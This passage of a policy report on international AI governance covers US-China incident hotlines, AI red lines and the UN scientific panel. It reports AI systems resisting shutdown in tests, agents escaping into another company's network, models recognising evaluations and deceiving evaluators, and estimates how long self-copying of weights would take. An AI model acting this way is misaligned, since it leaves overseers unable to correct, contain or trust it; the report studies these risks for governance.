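| Incident hotline | Once they define a serious incident | Some embarrassment | Silence may go unnoticed |
| Notice of dangerous tests | Hard to define | Some secrecy | Tests are easy to hide |
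| Keeping dangerous models from non-state groups | Publication is clear, poor security is not | Publishing some models | Publication is visible |
| Limits on training | Only with a threshold they keep revising | Income and military power | Needs inspections |

The incident hotline comes closest to the Lima statement, and the two governments have already agreed to one. The July breach at Hugging Face shows why it would be useful. If an American company's agents had escaped into a Chinese power company's network instead, Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for an attack. A prompt call could prevent retaliation, and the caller would risk little more than embarrassment.

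The new channel would help, though, only if one government called and the other answered. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats could not reach Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. By contrast, American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the new channel or what would follow an alert. The White House also cannot warn Beijing about an incident that a company has not disclosed, and American law did not require OpenAI to disclose its July breach.

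Missile launches provide a good precedent for giving notice of dangerous tests. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union notified each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, and China notified Washington before it fired one into the Pacific in September 2024. Satellites can detect a missile launch, so a country that fails to give notice will probably have to explain itself, but nobody outside a laboratory can see a test of AI agents. Giving notice of an AI test would also tell a rival what the laboratory is working on. A promise to give notice only of tests in which agents with strong hacking skills have some connection to the internet might be more acceptable, because those are the tests that could reach the other country.

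Both governments have a clear interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, as Esposito (2026) argues in *When Guardrails Become the Stakes*. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* writes that Beijing worries American companies will develop powerful hacking tools and deny China access to them while Chinese networks remain exposed. This worry gives Beijing a reason to support common practices on misuse and cyber escalation.

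Nuclear diplomacy offers another precedent from 2004, when the UN Security Council, including the United States, China and Russia, unanimously required every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. The nuclear powers did not have to give up any of their own weapons. The United States and China would have to give up more under a similar rule for AI, because companies in both countries publish model weights. AsiaOne reports that Bessent already complains about "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use. A ban on publishing models found in testing to help with biological weapons would affect few releases and be easy to monitor, since the weights would be on the internet.

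Limits on training have almost none of these features. They would deny both countries, for years, capabilities that they want, and each would need inspectors to confirm that the other was complying. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The same week, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and a government that holds this view will not easily give up its lead in exchange for limits on training.

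The Straits Times reports that the two governments plan to share methods for testing models before release. If they ever wanted to limit training, agreed tests would help them decide which results should stop it. But a good test of hacking ability also helps a developer improve that ability, so each side has a reason to keep its best tests to itself.

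## Prohibition campaigns and international red lines

The United States and China have so far promised each other only things that require little sacrifice. Campaigners try to make it harder for governments to refuse stronger commitments. They publicise the harm a weapon does and press every government to take a position, hoping that owning the weapon becomes embarrassing. This is the method of humanitarian disarmament, which seeks weapons treaties because of the harm weapons do to people. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic (2026), in *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament*, advises campaigners to adapt the method to harder times without giving up its principles. Since 2024, scientists and non-profits have tried something similar for AI by calling for "red lines".

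### The campaign against killer robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London in April 2013. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes it as an umbrella organisation for groups that want a pre-emptive ban, adopted before armies come to rely on the weapons. The early start helped get autonomous weapons onto the CCW's agenda within months, but did not produce a ban in time. Mills (2026) reported in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* that, by November 2026, supporters of a treaty were pointing to AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The campaign now has to persuade some armies to give up weapons they are using.

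The term "killer robots" greatly helped the early campaign against autonomous weapons. Before Human Rights Watch published its 2012 report, people often confused fully autonomous weapons with drones, according to the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. Opponents also gave many different reasons for their concern, from robots' inability to tell civilians from soldiers to the risk of more wars. The report made "killer robots" a separate issue. People don't need technical knowledge to understand the claim that a machine should not decide to kill a person.

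Campaigners also argued that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate, borrowing an argument that had worked against landmines. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warn that this argument can backfire, because a weapon that could tell soldiers from civilians would then seem acceptable. They would put human dignity first, an objection that would hold even with better sensors. Their warning looks sound, since the United States now defends autonomous weapons partly by arguing that they can spare civilians.

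IFSH's *How (not) to stop the killer robots* summarises two researchers' argument that states cannot ban autonomous weapons as a category in the way they banned other weapons. The researchers prefer a rule requiring meaningful human control over the critical steps in choosing and attacking a target. Most governments have also moved in that direction, but "meaningful human control" is harder to use as a campaign slogan than "ban killer robots", and it makes it easier for an army to claim that it already complies.

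The coalition is the campaign's clearest success. It grew to more than 180 organisations, and the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General took up its demand for a treaty. Fortune's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026) reports that they renewed the demand in August 2026. A month later, six governments, the UN human rights office, The Elders (a group of former leaders) and others sponsored a forum in New York that called for negotiations to begin in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). By the middle of the November conference, 98 states supported a treaty by the campaign's own count, published in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the coalition still lacked the governments whose objections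 mattered most.

Experts gave the campaign credibility. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer 2016) recounts that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter in 2015 warning of a "military AI arms race", and that the letter drew wide press coverage. The letter made the subject harder to dismiss as science fiction. But most of the signatories were not building weapons, so armies lost little by ignoring them.

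The 2026 deadline, set by Guterres and the Red Cross, concentrated diplomatic effort on one conference. Governments missed the deadline, and those that had caused the delay faced few consequences. The obvious penalty would have been a treaty negotiated outside the CCW. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed review conference, while the campaign against killer robots had stayed through two, partly because of the Covid pandemic. The 2026 conference was the third, and after such a long wait, opponents of a treaty had little reason to take the threat of leaving seriously.

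### Scientists propose red lines

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing under the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) they proposed that no AI system should:

- be able to make copies of itself, or improve itself, unless people expressly approve and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
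- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The last item helps keep tests for the others reliable, because a model that can deceive its evaluators may pass every test. The scientists also wanted governments to register large models and training runs. Under their proposal, countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Both leading AI powers were represented only by scientists, who could not commit their governments.

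The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed on 22 September 2025, at the start of the UN General Assembly's session. More than 200 people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. They asked governments to agree on red lines and have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

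The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website now lists more than 300 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, who later made the technical case for OpenAI's perplexity limit, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW. Unlike most signatories of the 2015 letter, some build the technology they want to restrain. They have some influence because their employers need them. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to keep the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic had refused to drop.

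Signing still requires little of a signatory. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, endorsed the call, but it was one of the companies that had not published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul.

### A call without lines

The signed text lists dangers, including engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and loss of human control, but does not specify what governments should forbid. The campaign's website gives examples of red lines in its FAQ, where the organisers add that the campaign does not endorse any specific one.

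One critic objected that the signatories might have had completely different policies in mind. The critic also thought most of the examples were too vague to count as lines. Governments already use AI for mass surveillance, for instance, and some models arguably already help with weapons of mass destruction. The critic wrote a mock red line against AI systems that threaten a substantial share of jobs, and asked what in the call would exclude such a line.

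An organiser replied that the call was a first step and that finding the best red lines would come next. The breadth was deliberate, and a technical body could define the thresholds and revise them as the science changed. The organiser also argued that even an arbitrary threshold can be useful. Regulators who accept a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year at a nuclear plant could have picked another number, but engineers can design to the one they picked.

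That is a good answer to the complaint that AI has no natural thresholds, but not to the complaint about consent, because someone who signs a broad text has not agreed to any particular limit. The weapons campaign also gained support with a broad phrase, and states then spent years arguing over which weapons it covered. Red lines for AI postpone a larger argument, because negotiators would first have to choose among nuclear launch, children's safety and several other subjects. Workshop organisers report that the same six areas came up independently in every workshop. This is modestly encouraging, but people chosen for their interest in red lines probably agree more easily than governments.

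### Acts, capabilities and uses

The organisers sort their examples into uses and behaviours. It helps to divide the behaviours further into what an AI system does and what it can do. The table lists examples from the Beijing statement and the *Global Call*, along with some from *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website.

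| Kind | Red lines proposed |
|--|--|
| Acts by an AI system | Unduly increasing its own power (Beijing); giving detailed help with biological weapons, claiming to be human (OECD website) |
| Capabilities | Copying or improving itself without approval, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks (Beijing and the Global Call); misleading its examiners (Beijing); resisting termination (Global Call) |
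| Uses by people | Delegating nuclear launch, killing without meaningful human control, mass surveillance and social scoring, undisclosed impersonation, sexual abuse material, manipulating children or large populations (Global Call) |

Small differences in wording move a red line from one row to another. A rule that no AI system may copy itself is broken when a system does so. Under the Beijing wording, a developer would break the rule by building a system able to copy itself without approval, even if it never did. Examiners can test for this ability before release, but copying a model takes much the same skills as maintaining a company's servers, which is work customers pay for. A workable rule would therefore have to cover the installed system, including its passwords and permissions, and not only the model's skills.

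### Three lines put to the test

A good candidate for an international agreement is clear, and outsiders can detect violations of it. It also matters who would have to give something up.

The OECD essay describes a red line against self-replication as easier to define than one against seeking power. Copying is an identifiable event, whereas a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power might or might not count as seeking power. Some cases are still unclear, such as an agent that opens a second session of the same model to share a task without copying any weights. The clearest version of the red line would prohibit a system from moving its own weights to a computer outside its operator's control.

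A developer has a fair chance of noticing an AI system copying its own weights to another server. The weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model take up 810 gigabytes, so sending them takes 108 minutes at one gigabit per second. At ten gigabits per second it takes about 11 minutes, which leaves much less time to react. A foreign government would not see the transfer unless it had monitors at the data centre. A ban on such copying is nearly impossible to police for models with published weights, because anyone may download a copy and an investigator might not be able to tell whether a person or an AI system had done so.

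Hardly anyone would lose from a rule against models copying themselves to escape. A ban on self-improvement, which the Beijing scientists put in the same red line, would set developers back because they use their current models to help build the next ones. Brakel (2026) argues in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* that governments should press companies to limit this practice until researchers have made it safe. One possible threshold, taken from OpenAI's safety framework, is several months of progress at five times the speed of 2024. A company that reached it would be asked to stop just when its research was going best. Negotiators would do better to handle copying and self-improvement separately, because a dispute over self-improvement could hold up a rule on copying that most developers could accept.

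A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons is clear, and the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima shows that rivals can accept it. WORLD's *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes* (2025) reports that Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, asked UN members in September 2025 to make human control of nuclear weapons legally binding, and that Guterres agreed.

The red line is less clear for decisions further from the launch itself. The *Global Call*'s example also covers "critical command-and-control decisions", which might include a decision to treat a radar signal as an attack. Guterres went further in November 2026, when he told the Security Council that integrating AI with nuclear command, control and communications was a recipe for catastrophe (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Outsiders could not easily check compliance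 with any version of the rule. This matters more for the wider rule than for one limited to the launch decision, because armies want better warning systems and so would have reason both to resist the wider rule and to cheat on it.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The other 184 UN members would give up nothing under either version, so a large majority in favor of such a treaty would be weak evidence that it would succeed.

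A red line against undisclosed AI impersonation of humans is hard to draw in ordinary cases. A help-desk chatbot called Emma that never mentions being a machine probably deceives some customers, while a chatbot playing a detective in a story its user asked for deceives nobody. An email that a model wrote and a person sent under their own name is somewhere in between. Lawmakers can handle most of these cases by requiring a truthful answer to anyone who sincerely asks whether they are dealing with AI, and a notice wherever a reasonable person might be misled. The EU's AI Act already requires chatbots to be designed so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.

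Violations by a legitimate company are easy to find, since an inspector can simply start a conversation. If a chatbot falsely claims to be human in one conversation out of 200, the chance of catching it at least once in n conversations is

1 − 0.995^n

which reaches 95% after about 600 conversations. A regulator could automate that in an afternoon. Fraudsters who run an open model from another country would not be on the inspector's list, and neither would an intelligence agency with a network of fake accounts.

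This rule would require many more organisations to change their practices than a nuclear rule would, including call centres, advertisers, political campaigns and companies that sell artificial companions. Most would lose only a little, though a companion app might lose more if its appeal depends on the illusion. Since national consumer law can deal with most of these businesses, the case for a treaty rests mainly on cross-border fraud and covert propaganda. Governments would probably cooperate on fraud, but they have less reason to expose their own propaganda.

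### Can a stigma form around a product?

More than a billion people use AI, which makes it much harder to stigmatise than landmines or cluster munitions. Governments also seem to treat products differently from weapons. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said in September 2026 that his government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of what they produced (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)).

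Defenders of red lines answer that they want to prohibit only a few narrow behaviours, not the product. Drunk driving is one precedent. Over a billion people also drive, and in many countries drunk driving became shameful without any stigma attaching to cars. Norway set the first legal limit for alcohol in a driver's blood in 1936. The number was somewhat arbitrary, but it gave police something to measure and drivers a rule they could follow.

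Public condemnation supports red lines on uses of AI better than red lines on capabilities. People already condemn anyone who uses AI to make sexual images of a child, and they would condemn a government that let software launch a nuclear weapon. But a developer may not know that a new model has a forbidden capability, and until that capability causes harm, the public has nobody to blame and campaigners have no victims to bring to negotiations in Geneva.

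A narrow red line can also have broad consequences if lawmakers demand strong proof of compliance. The OECD essay compares red lines to the safety rules for nuclear plants and would require developers to show with high confidence, before release, that their systems will not cross them. It concedes that many current language models "probably" could not meet that standard. For example, to be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million conversations, a tester needs about three million conversations in a row without a failure. Even that would not be enough, because attackers search for questions that cause failures rather than asking at random.

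Under such a standard, a rule against helping with biological weapons would take most chatbots off the market. The essay accepts that developers might have to rethink how they build AI. A government that wants to keep today's products would have to settle for weaker evidence, such as adversarial tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and models would sometimes break the rule. Some campaigners want the broader result. More than 60 organisations and experts have asked for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Their demand is more consistent with the strict standard of proof, but in making it they give up the argument that ordinary users have nothing to lose.

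### The leaders' call and the 2026 goal

Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, gathered support for a joint statement, which appeared on 21 September 2026 as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries signed at the start, along with the president of the European Commission. By the next day the count was 21 countries, among them Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. They asked for:

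- safety protocols from companies, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation
- common standards among governments, and shared reports of serious incidents
- UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The statement sets no threshold and prohibits nothing. It directs its demand for mandatory testing at companies, although only governments can make testing mandatory. It goes further than the Bletchley declaration on institutions, but only by calling on states to explore creating one.

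A country can join such a coalition and support limits on other countries' products while resisting limits on its own, as Turkey did. In September its foreign minister endorsed control of frontier AI, while its diplomats in Geneva insisted that the text on autonomous weapons should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Turkey exports armed drones but has no leading frontier AI developer. Several other signatories also lack one. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September.

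AI companies were more willing to accept outside control than arms makers usually are. On 23 September the heads of several AI firms asked the UN to help control the technology they were building, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Brakel says the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had also proposed on-site inspectors, but warns governments not to give the companies protection from lawsuits in return. But the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

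By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on international red lines, and they will almost certainly miss the *Global Call*'s deadline. The organisers' plan was more modest than their headline demand. They hoped that states would endorse some initial lines at the New Delhi summit in February, but the summit's declaration contained none. They also hoped that by the end of the year either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of ministers would issue a statement launching them. The leaders' call comes closest to such a statement, but it does not launch negotiations. The organisers also count US Vice President JD Vance among the supporters of binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's speech to the General Assembly rejecting international control of AI.

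Guterres in effect set a new date at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, when he asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A framework for managing risks could include red lines but would not have to.

Deadlines helped the landmine campaign because Canada had promised to host a signing ceremony and had a group of governments working on a text. No government made a comparable promise for AI red lines in 2026. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has suggested starting with the states that host AI companies and those in their supply chains, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). That group would be much smaller than the coalition against killer robots, but its members would have AI companies or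 suppliers to regulate. Stanciuc reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement while the country chairs the G20, whose members include the United States and China.

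## The UN scientific panel and global dialogue on AI

The UN has two bodies devoted to civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who review research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and campaigners. Neither has a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but both are open to the whole world, and the General Assembly can renew or change them by majority vote.

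### The founding resolution

UN members agreed to create the panel and the dialogue in September 2024, in a non-binding agreement on digital technology called the Global Digital Compact. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set out the details in a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. At most two may share a nationality or affiliation, and all must disclose their conflicts of interest. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) reports that there were more than 2,600 candidates.

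The panel assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It publishes one report a year and can add short briefs on particular subjects. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can report that a safeguard often fails but cannot tell governments to ban models that rely on it. The resolution gives it no power to demand information from companies.

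The panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, which lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. The Dialogue has seven subjects, including safe AI systems, human rights, open models and the gap between rich and poor countries. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write their own summary afterwards, and governments do not have to agree on its wording.

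The resolution does not specify how either body should make decisions. According to the panel's first report, its members are in "broad consensus" but need not endorse every point. A single dissenter therefore cannot block a finding, although it is less clear how many could.

### Whether military AI is excluded

The resolution's preamble limits the activities of the panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain". This wording became stricter as diplomats revised the text. In one draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), "non-military" described only the Compact. The next draft said that the resolution did not cover military AI, and the July version extended the exclusion to everything the two bodies do.

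By contrast, the Assembly's separate resolution on military AI excludes civilian AI. The text quoted in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* covers military systems from design to decommissioning.

A general-purpose model does not fit neatly into either the civilian or the military category. The panel can study how often a chatbot makes mistakes when it summarises documents, but it probably could not ask whether officers should rely on such summaries when they choose targets. The same model could make the same mistake in both settings. The boundary still leaves the panel some room. Its September brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face dealt with a civilian accident, but the hacking skills it described would also interest armies.

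### The vote on the panel's members

The United States let the founding resolution pass without a vote, though it could easily have asked for one. At the same meeting, it called for a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and was the only country to oppose it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

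When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States asked for a vote. The appointments passed 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 UN members did not vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The representative said it should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

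The panel cannot regulate anything, so the American objection makes more sense as a worry about what the panel might lead to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expressed that worry to the Security Council in September 2026, saying that international discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Two of the 40 members are American and two are Chinese, which is the most the resolution allows for any one country. The two Americans are taking part in work that their government opposes. Under the CCW's rules, the American objection would have blocked the appointment of all 40 members.

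### The panel's first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its main findings on frontier AI concern the following:

- **Progress.** The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. According to one study, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months.
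- **Control.** Nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, some have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
- **Testing.** Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and governments mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models can also tell when someone is testing them.
- **Concentration.** American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies built 91% of the notable models.
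- **Capacity.** Most governments lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on governing AI.

The panel says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because they need evidence before they make major decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The evidence in the panel's own report soon became dated. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam. The model was allowed to use tools, so this score may not be strictly comparable with the one in the panel's report. Still, an annual report will clearly lag behind new developments, and the thematic briefs can help fill the gap.

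The report also records conflicting evidence. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. A government that knows only one of these results could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow (United Nations (2026)). This is a serious warning about missing safeguards, but governments cannot infer from it how likely a catastrophe is.

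### The first Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and people from over 1,000 companies, campaign groups and other organisations. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

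So many delegations could not have negotiated much in two days. Even with eight-hour days and only governments speaking, each would have had about six minutes to speak. Prepared statements took up much of the closing afternoon, according to the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

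- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Closing the gaps in computing power, data and skills requires sustained investment.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to meet.

None of these would require a developer to test a model or hold one back. The co-chairs also wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

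The emphasis on capacity reflects what many UN members want. When the Assembly adopted the founding resolution, the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, named capacity-building as one of its core priorities. China later urged the panel to treat it as a "core issue". A country without data centres or AI specialists has good reason to care more about getting access to AI than about limiting models it cannot build. If developing countries used their majority at the UN, they might therefore ask for investment before limits on frontier AI.

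### How the two bodies differ from the GGE

In the GGE, diplomats both assess the evidence and negotiate. The UN has separated these jobs for civilian AI, so that scientists assess the evidence and governments discuss how to respond.

| | GGE | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|--|--|--|--|
| Members | All CCW parties | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | All UN members, with companies and others |
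| Task | To formulate elements of an instrument until 2026, and to elaborate an instrument in 2027–28 | To assess research | To discuss and share experience |
| Decisions | Consensus | Broad agreement, with no rule in the resolution | None on a common text so far |
| Companies and campaigners | May attend, but not every meeting | May be consulted informally as experts | Take part in the plenary |
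| Subject | Autonomous weapons | Civilian AI | Civilian AI |
| Meetings | Two weeks in 2026 | Members arrange their own work | Up to two days a year |

The panel can publish a finding that Russia or the United States dislikes, because no government has to approve its reports. Both governments can ignore the finding, but a CCW protocol would be harder to ignore if they accepted it, because it would bind them.

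Companies have a much larger role in the Dialogue than in the GGE. This is sensible for frontier AI, because they know more about their models than any government does, but it also gives them a chance to lobby. Lobbying mattered little in July, when there was no agreed text to weaken, but it will matter more once governments start to write one.

### Missing science or missing will

How much a scientific panel can help depends on why governments have failed to agree. The weapons talks involved some factual disputes that a panel might have narrowed, such as whether autonomous weapons would spare civilians. Scientists could have compared the errors of human operators and machines, or measured how quickly an operator's assessment of a target goes out of date. The GGE heard from experts, but no independent group regularly reviewed the evidence on its behalf.

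Better evidence would have helped diplomats write the limits on time and area in the two-tier approach. It probably would not have rescued the November conference, because a study of drone accuracy would not have changed Russia's refusal to negotiate. The armies that opposed limits also knew more about their own weapons than an outside panel could have learned.

Science could matter more for frontier AI than for autonomous weapons, as the two-state model of an AI race suggests. Better evidence can raise a government's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, but this changes its decision only if the catastrophe would hurt its own country. Autonomous weapons mostly endanger foreigners, so a higher estimate gives their owners little reason to hold back. A government that fears an AI catastrophe at home may prefer restraint, as long as it expects its rival to hold back too.

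Scientists would therefore have to persuade both the American and Chinese governments, which is the best argument for an international panel. Each government may see a warning from the other country's scientists as a trick. Both have less reason to dismiss a report that their own scientists helped write, though the American government seems quite willing to do so.

The panel also depends on evidence that others produce. If an AI company finds a dangerous ability in a model it has not released, the panel may never hear of it. Governments that do not want to act can also use the scientific process as a reason to wait for the next report. Several states told the GGE in 2025 that it should keep studying existing law. The panel's warning about the evidence dilemma partly counters this tactic, because it gives governments a scientific reason not to wait for certainty.

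### What the climate panel achieved

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the obvious model for the UN scientific panel on AI. It describes its work as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Two UN agencies created it in 1988, it published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted a framework convention on climate change in 1992. This suggests that shared science can help start negotiations quickly when governments already have some interest in acting.

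It did much less to make governments cut emissions. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The senators objected to the cost and to the advantage that China and others would gain, and better climate science could not remove either. President Trump has set a similar condition for AI, that guardrails must not leave the United States far behind China.

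Governments approve each IPCC summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. This makes the findings hard for them to disown later, but it takes time and lets a reluctant government press for weaker wording. Governments can also withhold support from a report after approving it. At the 2018 climate conference in Poland, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" an IPCC report that governments had approved two months earlier. Climate conferences decide by consensus, so the four countries could stop the conference from welcoming it.

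Skipping that procedure lets the AI panel publish faster, but it means that no government has formally accepted the panel's findings. The panel's scientific task is also harder, because much of the best evidence on frontier models belongs to a few companies, whereas anyone can measure carbon dioxide in the air.

Science had more influence on the Montreal Protocol. Expert panels review the evidence for its members at least every four years, and the members can act on the findings by speeding up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, and the new schedule binds all members. The AI panel could similarly inform decisions to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve, but only after governments had agreed on a treaty that contains one.

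### The next steps and who can block them

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The panel's first full report is due by then. The resolution gives these co-chairs the extra task of holding consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. This will be the first time the process has to produce something governments agree on.

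The common understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms.

| Step | Who decides | Could one state block it? |
|--|--|--|
| Panel's report, 2027 | Its members | No |
| Co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue | The co-chairs | No |
| Common understandings | Governments, in consultations | Probably, if they insist on consensus |
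| Review of the Compact, and the panel's future | General Assembly | No, it can vote |
| A global framework on AI risks | Not yet settled | Depends on the forum |
| A Security Council decision | 15 members | Yes, any of the five permanent members |

The common understandings are the weakest point. The resolution has no rule for what happens if one government refuses to agree, and UN consultations of this kind usually continue until nobody objects, so the United States could hold out for a text with almost no substance. The co-chairs could still publish the majority's view in their own name, or a group of states could submit it to the General Assembly as a draft resolution.

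The Assembly normally decides by a simple majority of those voting, or by two-thirds on important matters such as peace and security, and abstentions do not count. The February result, 117 to 2, would have easily met either requirement. Members prefer to adopt large agreements without a vote, but they can vote to stop obstruction. In September 2024 Russia tried to amend the package that contained the Global Digital Compact just before its adoption. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, and then adopted the package without a vote. The CCW's parties could not outvote Russia in this way when it blocked their agenda in November 2026.

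In its submission to the Dialogue, CFG asked governments to keep open the option of General Assembly resolutions so that most countries could move "without being blocked". But such resolutions would not bind the United States. It could also make the panel's work harder without a veto, because it is the largest contributor to the UN's regular budget, and the panel and the Dialogue rely on the UN's existing resources and voluntary donations.

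The Security Council can bind every UN member, and the exclusion of military AI does not apply to it. At France's initiative, the Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from frontier AI on 23 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions, so it could act only on something all three wanted, such as keeping dangerous models from terrorists.

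### The call from Barbados

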